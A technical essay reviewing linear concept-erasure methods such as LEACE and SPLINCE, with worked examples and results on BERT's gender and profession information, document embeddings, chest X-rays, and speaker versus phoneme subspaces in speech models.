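LEACE guarantees linear erasure by giving every class the same average activation, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. If the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, no linear classifier can then have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation, so every class now has the same average score. Giving every example that score cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the classifier.

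The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit LEACE, not new data, nonlinear classifiers or groups within the data. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations on the biographies, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between the classifier's success rates for men and women in a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. Removing gender from the dataset as a whole had evidently left some gender information within individual professions.

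The aim of both studies was to reduce bias, so the relevant loss was the damage to profession from removing gender. Finding an asymmetry also required removing profession and testing gender.

### Four measures and three datasets

Naowarat and colleagues did this in 2026. Their framework estimates a subspace for concept A, then tests classifiers on the part of the activations inside that subspace and on what remains after removing it. Testing for both A and a second concept, B, gives four measures.

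| Measure | What it records | Part of the activations | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for A | Inside A's subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy for A | Left after removal | Low |
| Purity | Error rate for B | Inside A's subspace | High |
| Interference | Error rate for B | Left after removal | Low |

Retention and leakage together show whether the subspace contains all the information about A. High retention alone doesn't show this, because the same information may also exist outside the subspace. Purity and interference describe how the subspace relates to B.

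They define interference as the error rate after removal, so the loss is that rate minus the error rate before removal. They train every classifier after the projection, so all their results are for refitted probes.

Naowarat and colleagues use separate datasets to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them. Earlier work often used the same data for the first two steps, in which case LEACE has no leakage by construction. Using separate data also tests whether the subspace generalises. For the biographies, they found the subspaces on the training set, trained the probes on the smaller development set and measured accuracy on the test set.

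### What the removals did

They compared five ways of estimating a subspace, with random subspaces as a control. Two methods use probe directions. Multinomial logistic regression gives one weight vector per class, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions that best separate the classes, assuming all classes have the same noise covariance. Two others use averages. Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) takes the span of the class averages, and COV takes the span of the covariances between activations and labels, which for gender is just the mean difference. The fifth method is LEACE.

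The table gives their results for BERT before any further training, with error rates converted to accuracies.

| Estimator | Gender, after removing gender | Profession, after removing gender | Profession, after removing profession | Gender, after removing profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 99.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 99.1% |
| Random subspace | 99.1% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 99.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 74.5% | 63.8% | 99.2% |
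| LDA | 99.0% | 74.7% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| CPCA | 58.2% | 69.5% | 29.8% | 85.2% |
| COV | 58.6% | 73.5% | 30.0% | 84.8% |
| LEACE | 58.6% | 73.5% | 30.0% | 84.9% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 53.5% |

With LEACE, removing gender lowers profession accuracy by 1.2 points, while removing profession lowers gender accuracy by 14.2 points. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so it is fairer to measure each loss as a share of the gap between the original accuracy and the accuracy of guessing. Profession loses 3% of that gap and gender loses 31%. The test set has almost 100,000 biographies, so random variation in which examples were chosen cannot explain a difference this large.

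The discriminability of gender falls from about 4.7 to 2.1, a loss of roughly 81% in d². This conversion assumes Gaussian clouds, but it shows that the damage is larger than the drop from 99.1% to 84.9% might suggest.

Profession drops 5.2 points when CPCA removes gender, compared with 1.2 when COV or LEACE does. This is probably because the paper's formula for CPCA uses the class averages without first subtracting the overall average. The averages for men and women then span two dimensions, one of which has little to do with gender. Even with CPCA, gender itself drops 13.9 points, more than profession does.

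The results for COV and LEACE differ by at most 0.1 points in every column. Holstege and colleagues' theorem predicts this because the two methods remove the same directions. LEACE changes the activations less, but this gives a refitted probe no advantage.

On new data, LEACE also falls short of its guarantee. A probe still identifies gender with 58.6% accuracy, five points above guessing. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT models trained further on the profession task, the probe's accuracy was 68.5%.

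The asymmetry remained after that further training. Removing gender with LEACE left profession accuracy unchanged at 84.1%, while removing profession lowered gender accuracy from 96.1% to 86.2%.

### Why the probe-based removals do no damage

With logistic regression or LDA, removing either concept harms the other by at most 0.2 points, so there is no asymmetry to explain. A researcher who used only logistic regression would conclude that gender and profession do not interfere in BERT.

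Part of the reason is that these removals remove little of the information they target. After the logistic-regression subspace for gender is removed, a new probe still identifies gender with 98.7% accuracy. After the same removal for profession, a new probe identifies profession with 63.8% accuracy, down from 74.7% but far above the 30% expected from guessing.

Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the same concept can be read from several directions. They infer this from purity and interference together. A gender probe given only the logistic-regression subspace for profession is right 86.5% of the time, so this subspace contains a good deal of gender information. But deleting it does not reduce the accuracy of gender prediction, so the activations outside it must contain that information too.

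The biographies give some reason to expect redundancy. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. Their classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, using words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". An ordinary biography contains these clues as well as several pronouns, so BERT can detect gender from many signals.

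The random control supports redundancy even more strongly. A probe identifies gender with 95.4% accuracy from 28 random directions out of 768. The worked model would predict only about 67% if the noise were equal in every direction. The most plausible explanation is that BERT's noise is concentrated in a few directions, so a probe can combine the 28 readings to cancel most of it. This kind of redundancy can arise from a single mean difference spread over many coordinates, without BERT storing separate copies of gender.

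However, 95.4% is higher than the 86.5% from the logistic-regression subspace, so the profession probes' directions contain less gender information than random ones. This fits the worked model. For a profession probe, the differences between male and female nurses are noise, and a good probe avoids noisy directions. Deleting the probe's directions would then preserve gender information both because that information is redundant and because those directions contain less of it. The paper does not discuss this second reason, but it follows from the paper's own control.

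LEACE combines the two kinds of direction. The part of the activations inside its profession subspace depends only on probe scores, as the formula with w shows, while the removal deletes the mean differences. Probes on the part inside the subspace therefore reach the same accuracy as with LDA, 76.0% for profession and 73.4% for gender, and the results for what is left after removal match COV's. So LEACE's profession subspace can look nearly free of gender compared with COV's, from which a probe reads gender with 99.2% accuracy, even though removing either does the same damage.

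### Dimension or correlation?

Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the number of dimensions, since profession has up to 27 directions and gender only one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing 28 random directions as a control leaves gender at 99.1%. The profession averages must therefore differ specifically along directions that carry gender.

An obvious reason for this is that gender and profession are correlated in the data. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022), women make up 90.8% of the nurses in the training set, 49.4% of the physicians and 14.8% of the surgeons. Guessing the more common gender in each profession would be right for 62.7% of the people, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "male". *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) likewise gives 62% as the accuracy of predicting gender from occupation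 alone.

To see how this affects the averages, suppose that women's activations differ from men's by the same vector g in every profession. The average activation for profession p is then

(average for the men in p) + (share of women in p) × g

The average nurse and the average surgeon therefore differ by 0.76g in addition to whatever distinguishes the two jobs. Removing the mean differences between professions also removes some of g.

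Even a weak correlation, like the one behind the gain from 53.9% to 62.7%, can cause this much damage, because projection removes a direction completely, however short the mean difference that defined it. Physicians and surgeons write similar biographies, and their averages differ by 0.346g plus a vector for the difference between the jobs. If that vector is perpendicular to g and 0.346 times as long, the mean difference lies at 45 degrees to g. Removing this direction alone would delete half of g's squared length, and the procedure also removes 26 others.

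Correlation and dimension are therefore compatible explanations. Correlation can explain why the two subspaces overlap, and dimension can explain why the overlap damages gender more than profession. In the worked model, both removals involve the same total overlap, but profession's share is spread over 27 dimensions. If gender loses 81% of its d², profession should lose an average of about 81/27 = 3% across its dimensions. This estimate is rough because the noise within professions differs from the noise within genders, but it fits the small loss in the table.

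Other experiments show that correlation can cause a loss without any difference in dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues removed dialect (African American or Standard American English) from the activations of a classifier that judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Dialect and sentiment each had two values. When the dialects were equally common among positive and negative tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop is the loss of a shortcut, since dialect helped to predict sentiment in this sample. But 67% is also eight points below the 75% in the balanced sample, so the removal probably deleted information about sentiment too.

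*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations more directly, using chest X-rays. It removes the concept of a chest tube and tests a classifier for collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with such a tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The paper shows that the covariance between the activations and the tube label is the sum of two parts. One comes from differences between images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The other comes from the difference between the diagnoses, multiplied by how strongly the labels are associated. LEACE removes their sum. The paper's variant removes only the first part, which it estimates separately for each diagnosis.

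The classifier's score is how often it ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE, which removed one direction, lowered a refitted linear classifier's score from 0.907 to 0.731. The variant removed up to two directions but lowered the score only to 0.865. Most of the damage in this case came from the correlation between the labels.

A similar test would work on the biographies. For each profession, one would average the activations of the men and of the women separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. The midpoints do not depend on how many women are in each profession, but they still span up to 27 dimensions. One would remove that subspace and compare gender accuracy with the accuracy after the original removal, using a test set with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. If the overlap comes from the correlation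 between gender and profession in this dataset, gender accuracy should return to nearly 99%. If it stays near 85%, that correlation is not the cause.

The second result could still reflect a correlation in BERT's training text. "Nurse" probably occurs more often with "she" than with "he" in that text, so BERT may place even a male nurse's biography further towards the female side. Balancing the biographies would not remove this association. It would only show that the overlap comes from the network and not from the sample. The training set also includes only 88 female rappers and 136 female DJs, so the midpoints for these professions would be imprecise, and it would be best to leave both professions out.

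One could test the role of dimension by replacing the 28 professions with one pair at a time, so that profession and gender each have one direction. Women make up 49.5% and 49.4% of the two groups in a pair of journalists and physicians, but their shares among nurses and surgeons are very different. If correlation produces the overlap, removing the difference between nurses and surgeons should harm gender much more than removing the difference between journalists and physicians. If dimension produces the asymmetry, the asymmetry should largely disappear for both pairs, with gender and profession losing about the same fraction of their d².

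## Removing gender while protecting profession

LEACE keeps the overall change to the activations small, but it uses no information about profession, so even a small change can damage features that a profession classifier depends on. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) called existing removal methods "overzealous" because they also delete part of the features that the main task should use. In 2025 Holstege and colleagues published SPLINCE, a method that takes labels for two concepts, one to remove and one to protect.

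### Two constraints

SPLINCE changes the activations so that their covariance with gender becomes zero, which gives linear erasure, while their covariance with profession stays the same. For a profession label with two values, such as nurse and surgeon, the difference between the two professions' mean activations therefore keeps its length and direction.

Many linear maps satisfy both constraints. SPLINCE is the one that changes the activations least on average, and Holstege and colleagues prove that it is unique. For two concepts with two values each, it works out as

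x' = x − a × (v · (x − m)) / (v · a)

Here a is gender's mean difference and m is the average activation, as in the formula for LEACE. The only change is that v replaces the gender probe's weights w. Both methods move each activation along a and differ only in how far they move it. In LEACE, the gender probe's score determines the distance. If nurses score higher than surgeons on that probe, the two professions move by different amounts on average, which changes the difference between their average activations.

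To prevent this, SPLINCE replaces w with v, which is w minus a multiple of the profession probe's weights. SPLINCE chooses the multiple so that v · b = 0, where b is the difference between the two professions' means. The average nurse and the average surgeon then have the same score on v, so the resulting oblique projection moves them equally far and b doesn't change.

### Four people on a plane

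Take an invented network whose activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the people are women and half are nurses, but 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men, so the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. (The real biographies are more lopsided for this pair of jobs.)

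Because most women in the data are nurses, the average woman is at (1, 0.6) and the average man at (−1, −0.6). This gives a = (2, 1.2), and the same reasoning gives b = (1.2, 2). In two dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to b, so v = (1, −0.6) and v · a = 1.28. A typical female nurse at (1, 1) scores 0.4 on v. SPLINCE subtracts (0.4/1.28)a, which is (0.625, 0.375), and leaves (0.375, 0.625).

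| Typical person | Share of the data | Before | After SPLINCE | After ordinary projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.375, 0.625) | (−0.18, 0.29) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−1, 1) | (1.5, 2.5) | (−0.71, 1.18) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (1, −1) | (−1.5, −2.5) | (0.71, −1.18) |
| Male surgeon | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.375, −0.625) | (0.18, −0.29) |

Both methods move every point parallel to a. Ordinary projection moves it onto the line perpendicular to a, while SPLINCE moves it onto the line along b. After SPLINCE, the average nurse is 0.8 × (0.375, 0.625) + 0.2 × (1.5, 2.5) = (0.6, 1), the same as before. The average woman is 0.8 × (0.375, 0.625) + 0.2 × (−1.5, −2.5) = (0, 0), and so is the average man.

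The method fails if a and b point along the same line after whitening, because no map can both delete a direction and preserve it. In that case, v · a in the formula is zero. With 28 professions, the method fails if gender's mean difference lies entirely inside the profession subspace. This doesn't happen with BERT's activations on the biographies, since a probe could still identify gender with 84.9% accuracy after LEACE had removed profession.

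Problems start before the directions coincide, because the formula divides by v · a, which gets small as they approach each other. If the correlation in the invented network is 0.9 instead of 0.6, SPLINCE moves the typical male nurse to (9, 10). It preserves the covariance with profession exactly, but does so by moving a small minority of people very far out.

### Why refitting cancels the advantage

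By Holstege and colleagues' second theorem, projections that remove the same directions are equivalent for a linear probe refitted without a penalty on its weights.

If P and Q are the two projections, an activation x and its projection Qx differ only along the removed directions. P removes those directions too, so it gives the same result for x and Qx. Px can therefore be computed from Qx, and by the same argument Qx from Px. This means a linear classifier can produce the same scores after either projection, using different weights.

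In the invented network, SPLINCE keeps the gap between the average nurse and the average surgeon at 2 in the second number, but it raises the spread within each profession from 0.5 to 1.18. Ordinary projection shrinks the gap to 0.94 and leaves a spread of 0.56. After either method, the gap is about 1.7 times the spread, down from 4 times before the removal. SPLINCE restores the covariance by enlarging the gap and the spread together, and a refitted profession probe is right 80.2% of the time in both cases.

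The choice of projection does matter for frozen probes. In the worked model's three-number example, ordinary projection cut the frozen probe's accuracy on B from 98.3% to 67.0%. After SPLINCE, the same probe gets 93.4%, as good as a refitted one. LEACE also reaches 93.4% if the cut-off stays midway between the two average scores, but it narrows the gap between them from 18 to 15.3 (with balanced, independent labels in one dataset). SPLINCE keeps the gap at 18. The difference in gap matters if the frozen probe's cut-off is not midway, or if someone reads its scores as probabilities.

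The size of the gap between professions also matters for a refitted probe with a penalty on large weights, which is commonly used to limit overfitting. When the gap is small, the probe needs large weights to produce confident scores, and the penalty discourages them. The table shows how this changes with the correlation between gender and profession in the two-number network.

| Correlation | Profession accuracy, refitted without penalty | Weights needed after ordinary projection, relative to SPLINCE | Second number of a typical male nurse after SPLINCE |
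|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 |

As the correlation between gender and profession rises, SPLINCE should have a larger advantage with penalised and frozen classifiers, but the information available to any linear classifier shrinks by the same amount under every projection.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on *Bias in Bios* and Winobias. In each Winobias sentence, a model must decide which of two workers, such as a physician and a secretary, a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the sentences and goes against one in the rest. They found that SPLINCE outperformed the baselines on both datasets, removing the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task.

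Because LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction when gender has two values, the theorem implies that any advantage SPLINCE has over LEACE on the biographies must come from a penalty on the weights or from a classifier that was not fully retrained. There is also little damage to prevent in the natural data, where removing gender with LEACE lowered the score of Naowarat and colleagues' profession probe by only 1.2 points. Winobias seems a better use for SPLINCE, because a language model answers with its existing output layer, which is in effect a frozen classifier, and retraining it for every removal would take a lot of compute.

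Recovering the lost accuracy requires changing the network. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) refits LEACE repeatedly while the network that produces the activations is still training, so the network can adapt to the removal. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, task accuracy was 0.863 with this method and 0.607 when LEACE was applied to the same kind of network only after training. On a second face dataset, the accuracies were 0.756 and 0.527.

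### Does protecting profession bring gender back?

The covariance with profession that SPLINCE preserves may itself contain gender, as it does in the invented network. The protected difference b is (1.2, 2), and its first entry is for the number that originally encoded only gender. Because SPLINCE preserves b exactly, a frozen gender probe that reads the first number still gives nurses the same average "female" score as before, and surgeons the same average "male" score.

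This frozen probe identifies gender correctly 97.7% of the time before SPLINCE and 60.4% after. Linear erasure allows this because its guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. A gender probe refitted with an ordinary training loss would give everyone the same score. After LEACE or ordinary projection, the frozen probe is right only 39.6% of the time because it tends to classify nurses as men. A developer who wants a model's later layers to stop treating nurses as women should therefore be careful about protecting the raw profession label.

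He and colleagues prove a more general result, which also applies to LEACE. They split the overall difference between the averages for women and men into a part within professions and a part due to the correlation between gender and profession. Linear erasure makes the total difference zero. If gender and profession are correlated and the professions still have different averages, the part due to the correlation is not zero, so a difference between women and men in the same profession must cancel it. Some linear information about gender therefore remains within at least one profession. SPLINCE keeps the professions' averages apart by design, so it always leaves such information when gender and profession are correlated.

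The table of four people shows the cancellation. After SPLINCE, male nurses are four times as far from the centre as female nurses. Given one female and one male nurse, the remaining score would identify the woman 92.7% of the time. This figure is 79.2% when the correlation between gender and profession is 0.3, and 97.1% when it is 0.9. It falls to 50% only when the two are uncorrelated. LEACE and ordinary projection give the same figures because all three methods leave the same single number.

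He and colleagues also found the pattern in real data. In their chest X-rays, the diagnosis alone was enough to rank a patient with a chest tube above one without it about 88% of the time. After LEACE, an attacker could still use the activations to tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. The erasure looked successful only because an attacker who saw the activations but not the diagnosis did worse than a guess from the diagnosis.

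He and colleagues' argument weakens the common check of comparing an attacker's accuracy with that of guessing from the task label. In the study that refitted LEACE during training, attackers were no more accurate than such guessing on any of its three datasets. By He and colleagues' argument, this does not rule out leakage among people with the same task label.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the two-number network without noise, the surviving score is 0.4 for female nurses, 1.6 for male nurses, −0.4 for male surgeons and −1.6 for female surgeons. A classifier with three cut-offs, at −1, 0 and 1, would recover everyone's gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) find in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that existing removal methods are generally vulnerable to nonlinear attacks. Their method changes the activations gradually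 to block such attacks, and they measure how much performance on the main task drops along the way. The drop was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep concepts better separated.

Some methods protect the second concept more strictly than SPLINCE does. *OrthoEraser* (2026) subtracts only the part of the unwanted direction that is perpendicular to the protected ones. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) includes a removal method that makes each image's embedding perpendicular to the erased concept vector but keeps its dot product with every other concept vector. Keeping those dot products means that a profession score computed with b cannot change for any individual, so any gender information in that score also remains.

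The next table compares the information that remains in the two-number network under each of these goals, at a correlation of 0.6. The last row treats the *OrthoEraser* idea as a full projection, which leaves the same information as the removal that keeps every dot product.

| What the removal deletes | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Telling the woman from the man among two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
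| Nothing | at least 97.7% | at least 97.7% | at least 99.8% |
| Gender's overall mean difference (LEACE, SPLINCE) | 80.2% | 50% | 92.7% |
| The gender difference within professions (He and colleagues' variant) | 97.7% | 78.6% | 50% |
| The part of gender's direction perpendicular to profession's | 94.8% | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The accuracies are for refitted linear probes. No row has 50% accuracy for gender both overall and among nurses, and the proof by He and colleagues means that no linear method could achieve both without also destroying the profession signal. They connect this to a known conflict in fair classification between making decisions independent of gender overall and making them independent of gender among people with the same true label.

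The right goal depends on the use. If an employer wants shortlists on which gender has no linear effect overall, SPLINCE has the right goal. If the aim is to stop a system from treating male and female nurses differently, removing the difference within professions seems much better, and in this example it does not damage profession at all. The objection is therefore strong against using SPLINCE for the second purpose, but it applies more to the choice of goal than to the projection.

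### Splitting an activation into thousands of concepts

SPLINCE needs labels for the concept it protects. In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to protect nearly every other concept at once. Their example is an activation for "red apple". If the directions for "red" and "apple" are not perpendicular, projecting out "red" also removes some of "apple". So they first write the activation as a sum of a "red" part and an "apple" part, then drop only the "red" part.

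With two concept vectors in two dimensions, this is the same operation as SPLINCE. The female nurse's activation (1, 1) equals 0.3125a + 0.3125b. Dropping the first term leaves 0.3125b, which is (0.375, 0.625), as in the table of four people.

PaCE does this with 40,000 concept vectors. Luo and colleagues took the most frequent words in a standard collection of English texts, had GPT-4 write roughly 30 short passages for each, and extracted a direction from the language model's activations on those passages. GPT-4 also sorted the concepts into harmless and undesirable ones for a given goal, such as making the model less toxic.

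Concept vectors far outnumber dimensions, so infinitely many weighted sums of them reproduce the same activation. PaCE chooses one by balancing how well the sum fits the activation against a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then sets the coefficients of undesirable concepts to zero and adds back the residual, the part of the activation that the original sum did not reproduce, because this may contain useful information such as grammar.

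Ordinary projection is a special case of PaCE with only the undesirable concepts in the dictionary and no penalty. Without a vector for "apple" in the dictionary, projection attributes everything along the "red" direction to "red".

This flexibility has drawbacks. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, so part of an undesirable concept can end up in the residual, which PaCE keeps. The split is also unreliable for concepts with very similar directions, such as warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B, because a small change in the activation could shift a large amount from one coefficient to the other. Unlike LEACE and SPLINCE, PaCE does not guarantee linear erasure. Luo and colleagues report that it achieved leading results at the time on reducing toxicity, improving faithfulness and changing sentiment, while largely preserving the model's language ability. These tests evaluate the model's text, not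 whether a probe for a particular harmless concept still works.

Removing a concept can also affect concepts that nobody listed, even when their overlap with it is zero. Many systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which divides by their lengths. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) points out that projection shortens an embedding and so magnifies its similarity to everything that remains. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a component of 0.6 in the removed subspace. The rest has length 0.8, so any bias towards one of two groups in a perpendicular subspace is multiplied by 1/0.8, an increase of 25%. Removing the background from the embedding of a dog picture, for example, could strengthen its association with a breed.

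Gerych and colleagues instead rotate the embedding, replacing the removed part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to each group, such as "indoors" and "outdoors". This preserves the embedding's total length and its similarities to perpendicular concepts. A linear probe for breed would not reveal the problem, because its scores stay the same.

### Erasing the source or language of a document

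In some applications, removing one concept improves the other. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts and are used to group or search them by meaning. Texts from the same source or in the same language are often close together whatever their subject. A researcher who clusters senators' tweets and summaries of bills may therefore get clusters of tweets and clusters of summaries rather than clusters by topic.

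Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about a text's source or language from the embeddings of ten models. One test grouped newspaper articles and bill summaries into 21 clusters and compared the clusters with 21 policy topics that people had assigned. Purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster, rose for all ten models. For GIST-small, it rose from 0.380 to 0.549. Purity barely changed for some other combinations. With executive orders and newspapers, E5-small went from 0.289 to 0.290.

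In another test, each document had a counterpart about the same event from a different source or in a different language, and the task was to find it among thousands of texts. In one multilingual setting, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the correct counterpart rose from 18% to 83%.

A refitted topic probe could not have gained in this way, because a linear classifier can already ignore language by giving it no weight. A distance between embeddings has no weights to adjust, so it counts language as much as any other source of variation, and deleting language removes noise from the comparison. Removing language may therefore help a search engine while slightly harming a classifier trained on the same embeddings.

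Fan and colleagues checked for side effects by applying the fitted removals to a standard benchmark of unrelated datasets and tasks, and performance did not fall. This is reassuring for general use but roughly as expected, because erasing the difference between two sources removes only one direction among hundreds and should hardly affect most unrelated concepts.

Erasing the source is more likely to damage topics that are correlated with it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their projection changes the geometry of the remaining content, depending on how strongly that content is related to what they erase, and may introduce a bias of its own. If the French texts in a collection were mostly about farming and the German ones mostly about banking, removing language would also bring farming and banking closer together. An unrelated benchmark could miss this. A better test would compare topics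 equally common in both languages with topics much more common in one, and check whether the second group is damaged more.

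## Speaker and speech sounds: a concept that survives large removals

In the biographies, removing profession damaged gender, likely because the two are correlated. In speech, who is speaking and which sound they are making are almost uncorrelated, because English speakers all use the same phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words such as "bat" and "pat") at about the same rates. Removing either concept from a speech model's activations hardly affects a classifier for the other. But the speaker is very hard to remove completely, so a small loss for phonemes could mean either that the two concepts interfere little or that some speaker information remains.

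### Nearly perpendicular subspaces

The models in these experiments are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting missing or upcoming parts of the audio. They compute a new activation for every 10 or 20 milliseconds of speech.

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phonemes, then found the directions along which each set of averages varies most. In a model with 512 dimensions, they compared each of the 20 main speaker directions with the phoneme direction most similar to it. The absolute cosine averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. Random directions would give an average of about 0.1, so the overlap is close to chance.

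Training seems to create this separation. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed speaker directions one at a time from six trained models and two untrained ones. More of the variation among the phoneme averages remained in the trained models.

In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found the same separation in models trained on French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They also tested lexical tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes words in languages such as Mandarin. Tones overlapped with speakers somewhat more than phonemes did. The overlap between tones and phonemes was smallest for Mandarin recordings and largest for Thai, which matches how strongly tones and phonemes are statistically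 related in each language. Three tonal languages are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that correlated labels produce overlapping directions.

Pitch may explain why tones overlap more with speakers. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) split the activations of the model WavLM into a content part and a speaker part, and pitch appeared in both. The speaker part reflects a person's average pitch, while the content part reflects how pitch moves within an utterance. Removing speaker information may therefore harm a tone classifier more than a phoneme classifier.

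Liu and colleagues also trained probes after removing all 40 speaker directions. The speaker probe's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 17.7%, while the phoneme probe's went from 74.8% to 74.6%. In another test, a recording of "aba", for example, should be closer to another "aba" than to "apa". When the recordings came from different speakers, the removal reduced errors from 4.11% to 3.77%. This test compares distances, so removing directions can improve the results, as it did when documents were clustered by topic.

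Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mohamed and colleagues trained a speaker probe after removing phonemes, so the evidence on lost accuracy covered only how removing speaker information affected phoneme probes. Mohamed and colleagues measured the leftover variation after each kind of removal, but they trained their probes only on activations with nothing removed.

### Removing each concept and testing the other

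Naowarat and colleagues tested both directions in HuBERT, a model trained to predict masked stretches of speech. They applied the same five methods as for the biographies to its eleventh layer, which has 768 dimensions and does well on phonetic tasks. They fitted the subspaces on five hours of speech from 40 people, then trained the probes on 240 minutes from 40 other people and tested them on another 100 minutes from that second group. The table gives the probes' accuracies.

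| Estimator | Phonemes, after removing phonemes | Speaker, after removing phonemes | Speaker, after removing speaker | Phonemes, after removing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.8% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| Random subspace | 87.6% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 87.6% |
| Logistic regression | 85.6% | 77.4% | 63.0% | 87.6% |
| LDA | 86.0% | 78.0% | 63.6% | 87.6% |
| CPCA | 29.6% | 78.9% | 54.3% | 87.5% |
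| COV | 29.6% | 78.9% | 54.4% | 87.5% |
| LEACE | 29.6% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 87.5% |
| Always guessing the most common class | 7.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 7.8% |

Removing phonemes with LEACE lowers the speaker probe's score by 1.1 points, and removing the speaker lowers the phoneme probe's score by 0.3 points. Removing a similar number of random directions lowers the speaker probe's score by 2.4 points, so the 1.1-point loss is not evidence that the phoneme directions are important for recognising speakers.

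Random directions matter more to the speaker probe than phoneme directions do, probably because the network's activations for one speaker vary a lot with the sound they are making, and a good speaker probe already avoids such noisy directions, as in the worked model.

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the LEACE test at every layer of HuBERT, and interference was minimal in both directions throughout.

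The two removals differ much more in how well they remove their target concepts. LEACE removes 73% of the above-chance accuracy for phonemes and 33% for speakers.

### A subspace that misses new speakers

LEACE's guarantee did not apply here because the probes had to recognise 40 people who were not in the data used to fit LEACE. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspace on the probes' own training data, speaker accuracy fell to 2.7%, the level of guessing, while phoneme accuracy stayed close to its original value. Phoneme information can therefore survive the removal of everything a linear probe uses to tell 40 known speakers apart.

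Liu and colleagues had found a similar gap in their model. Removing a subspace fitted on 251 other people left speaker accuracy at 34.5%, about twice the 17.7% left by removing one fitted on the tested speakers.

A removal fitted to one set of speakers can miss most of the difference between new speakers. The differences between the averages of 40 speakers span at most 39 dimensions. If voices vary equally in 200 dimensions, the fitted subspace contains, on average, 39/200, or 19.5%, of the squared length of the difference between two new speakers. The other 80.5% remains after the removal, so with equal noise the discriminability of these two speakers falls by only about 10%.

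Real voices vary more along some directions than others. In WavLM, the main difference between speakers is strongly associated with pitch and gender, and any sample of 40 people will probably include it. The sample may not include whatever distinguishes two women with similar voices.

New recordings contain the same 39 phonemes, and the 40 speakers together provide many examples of each, but a refitted probe still identifies 29.6% of phonemes after LEACE. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that each activation also encodes the previous and next sounds, in subspaces perpendicular to the one for the current sound. This could explain the result, because a phoneme's average activation would then depend partly on its neighbours, which differ somewhat from one set of recordings to another.

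The information that speakers share also seems to fit into few dimensions. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) converted one person's speech into another's voice. It matched similar sounds from different speakers and split WavLM's activations into content shared by all speakers and a separate linear transformation for each speaker. With 16 of the 1,024 dimensions for content, a speech recogniser got fewer than 4% of the characters wrong in the converted speech, and 24 dimensions gave the best result. Imitating the target voice well took about 100 dimensions. Above 200, the imitation got worse, probably because the original speaker's voice leaked into the content.

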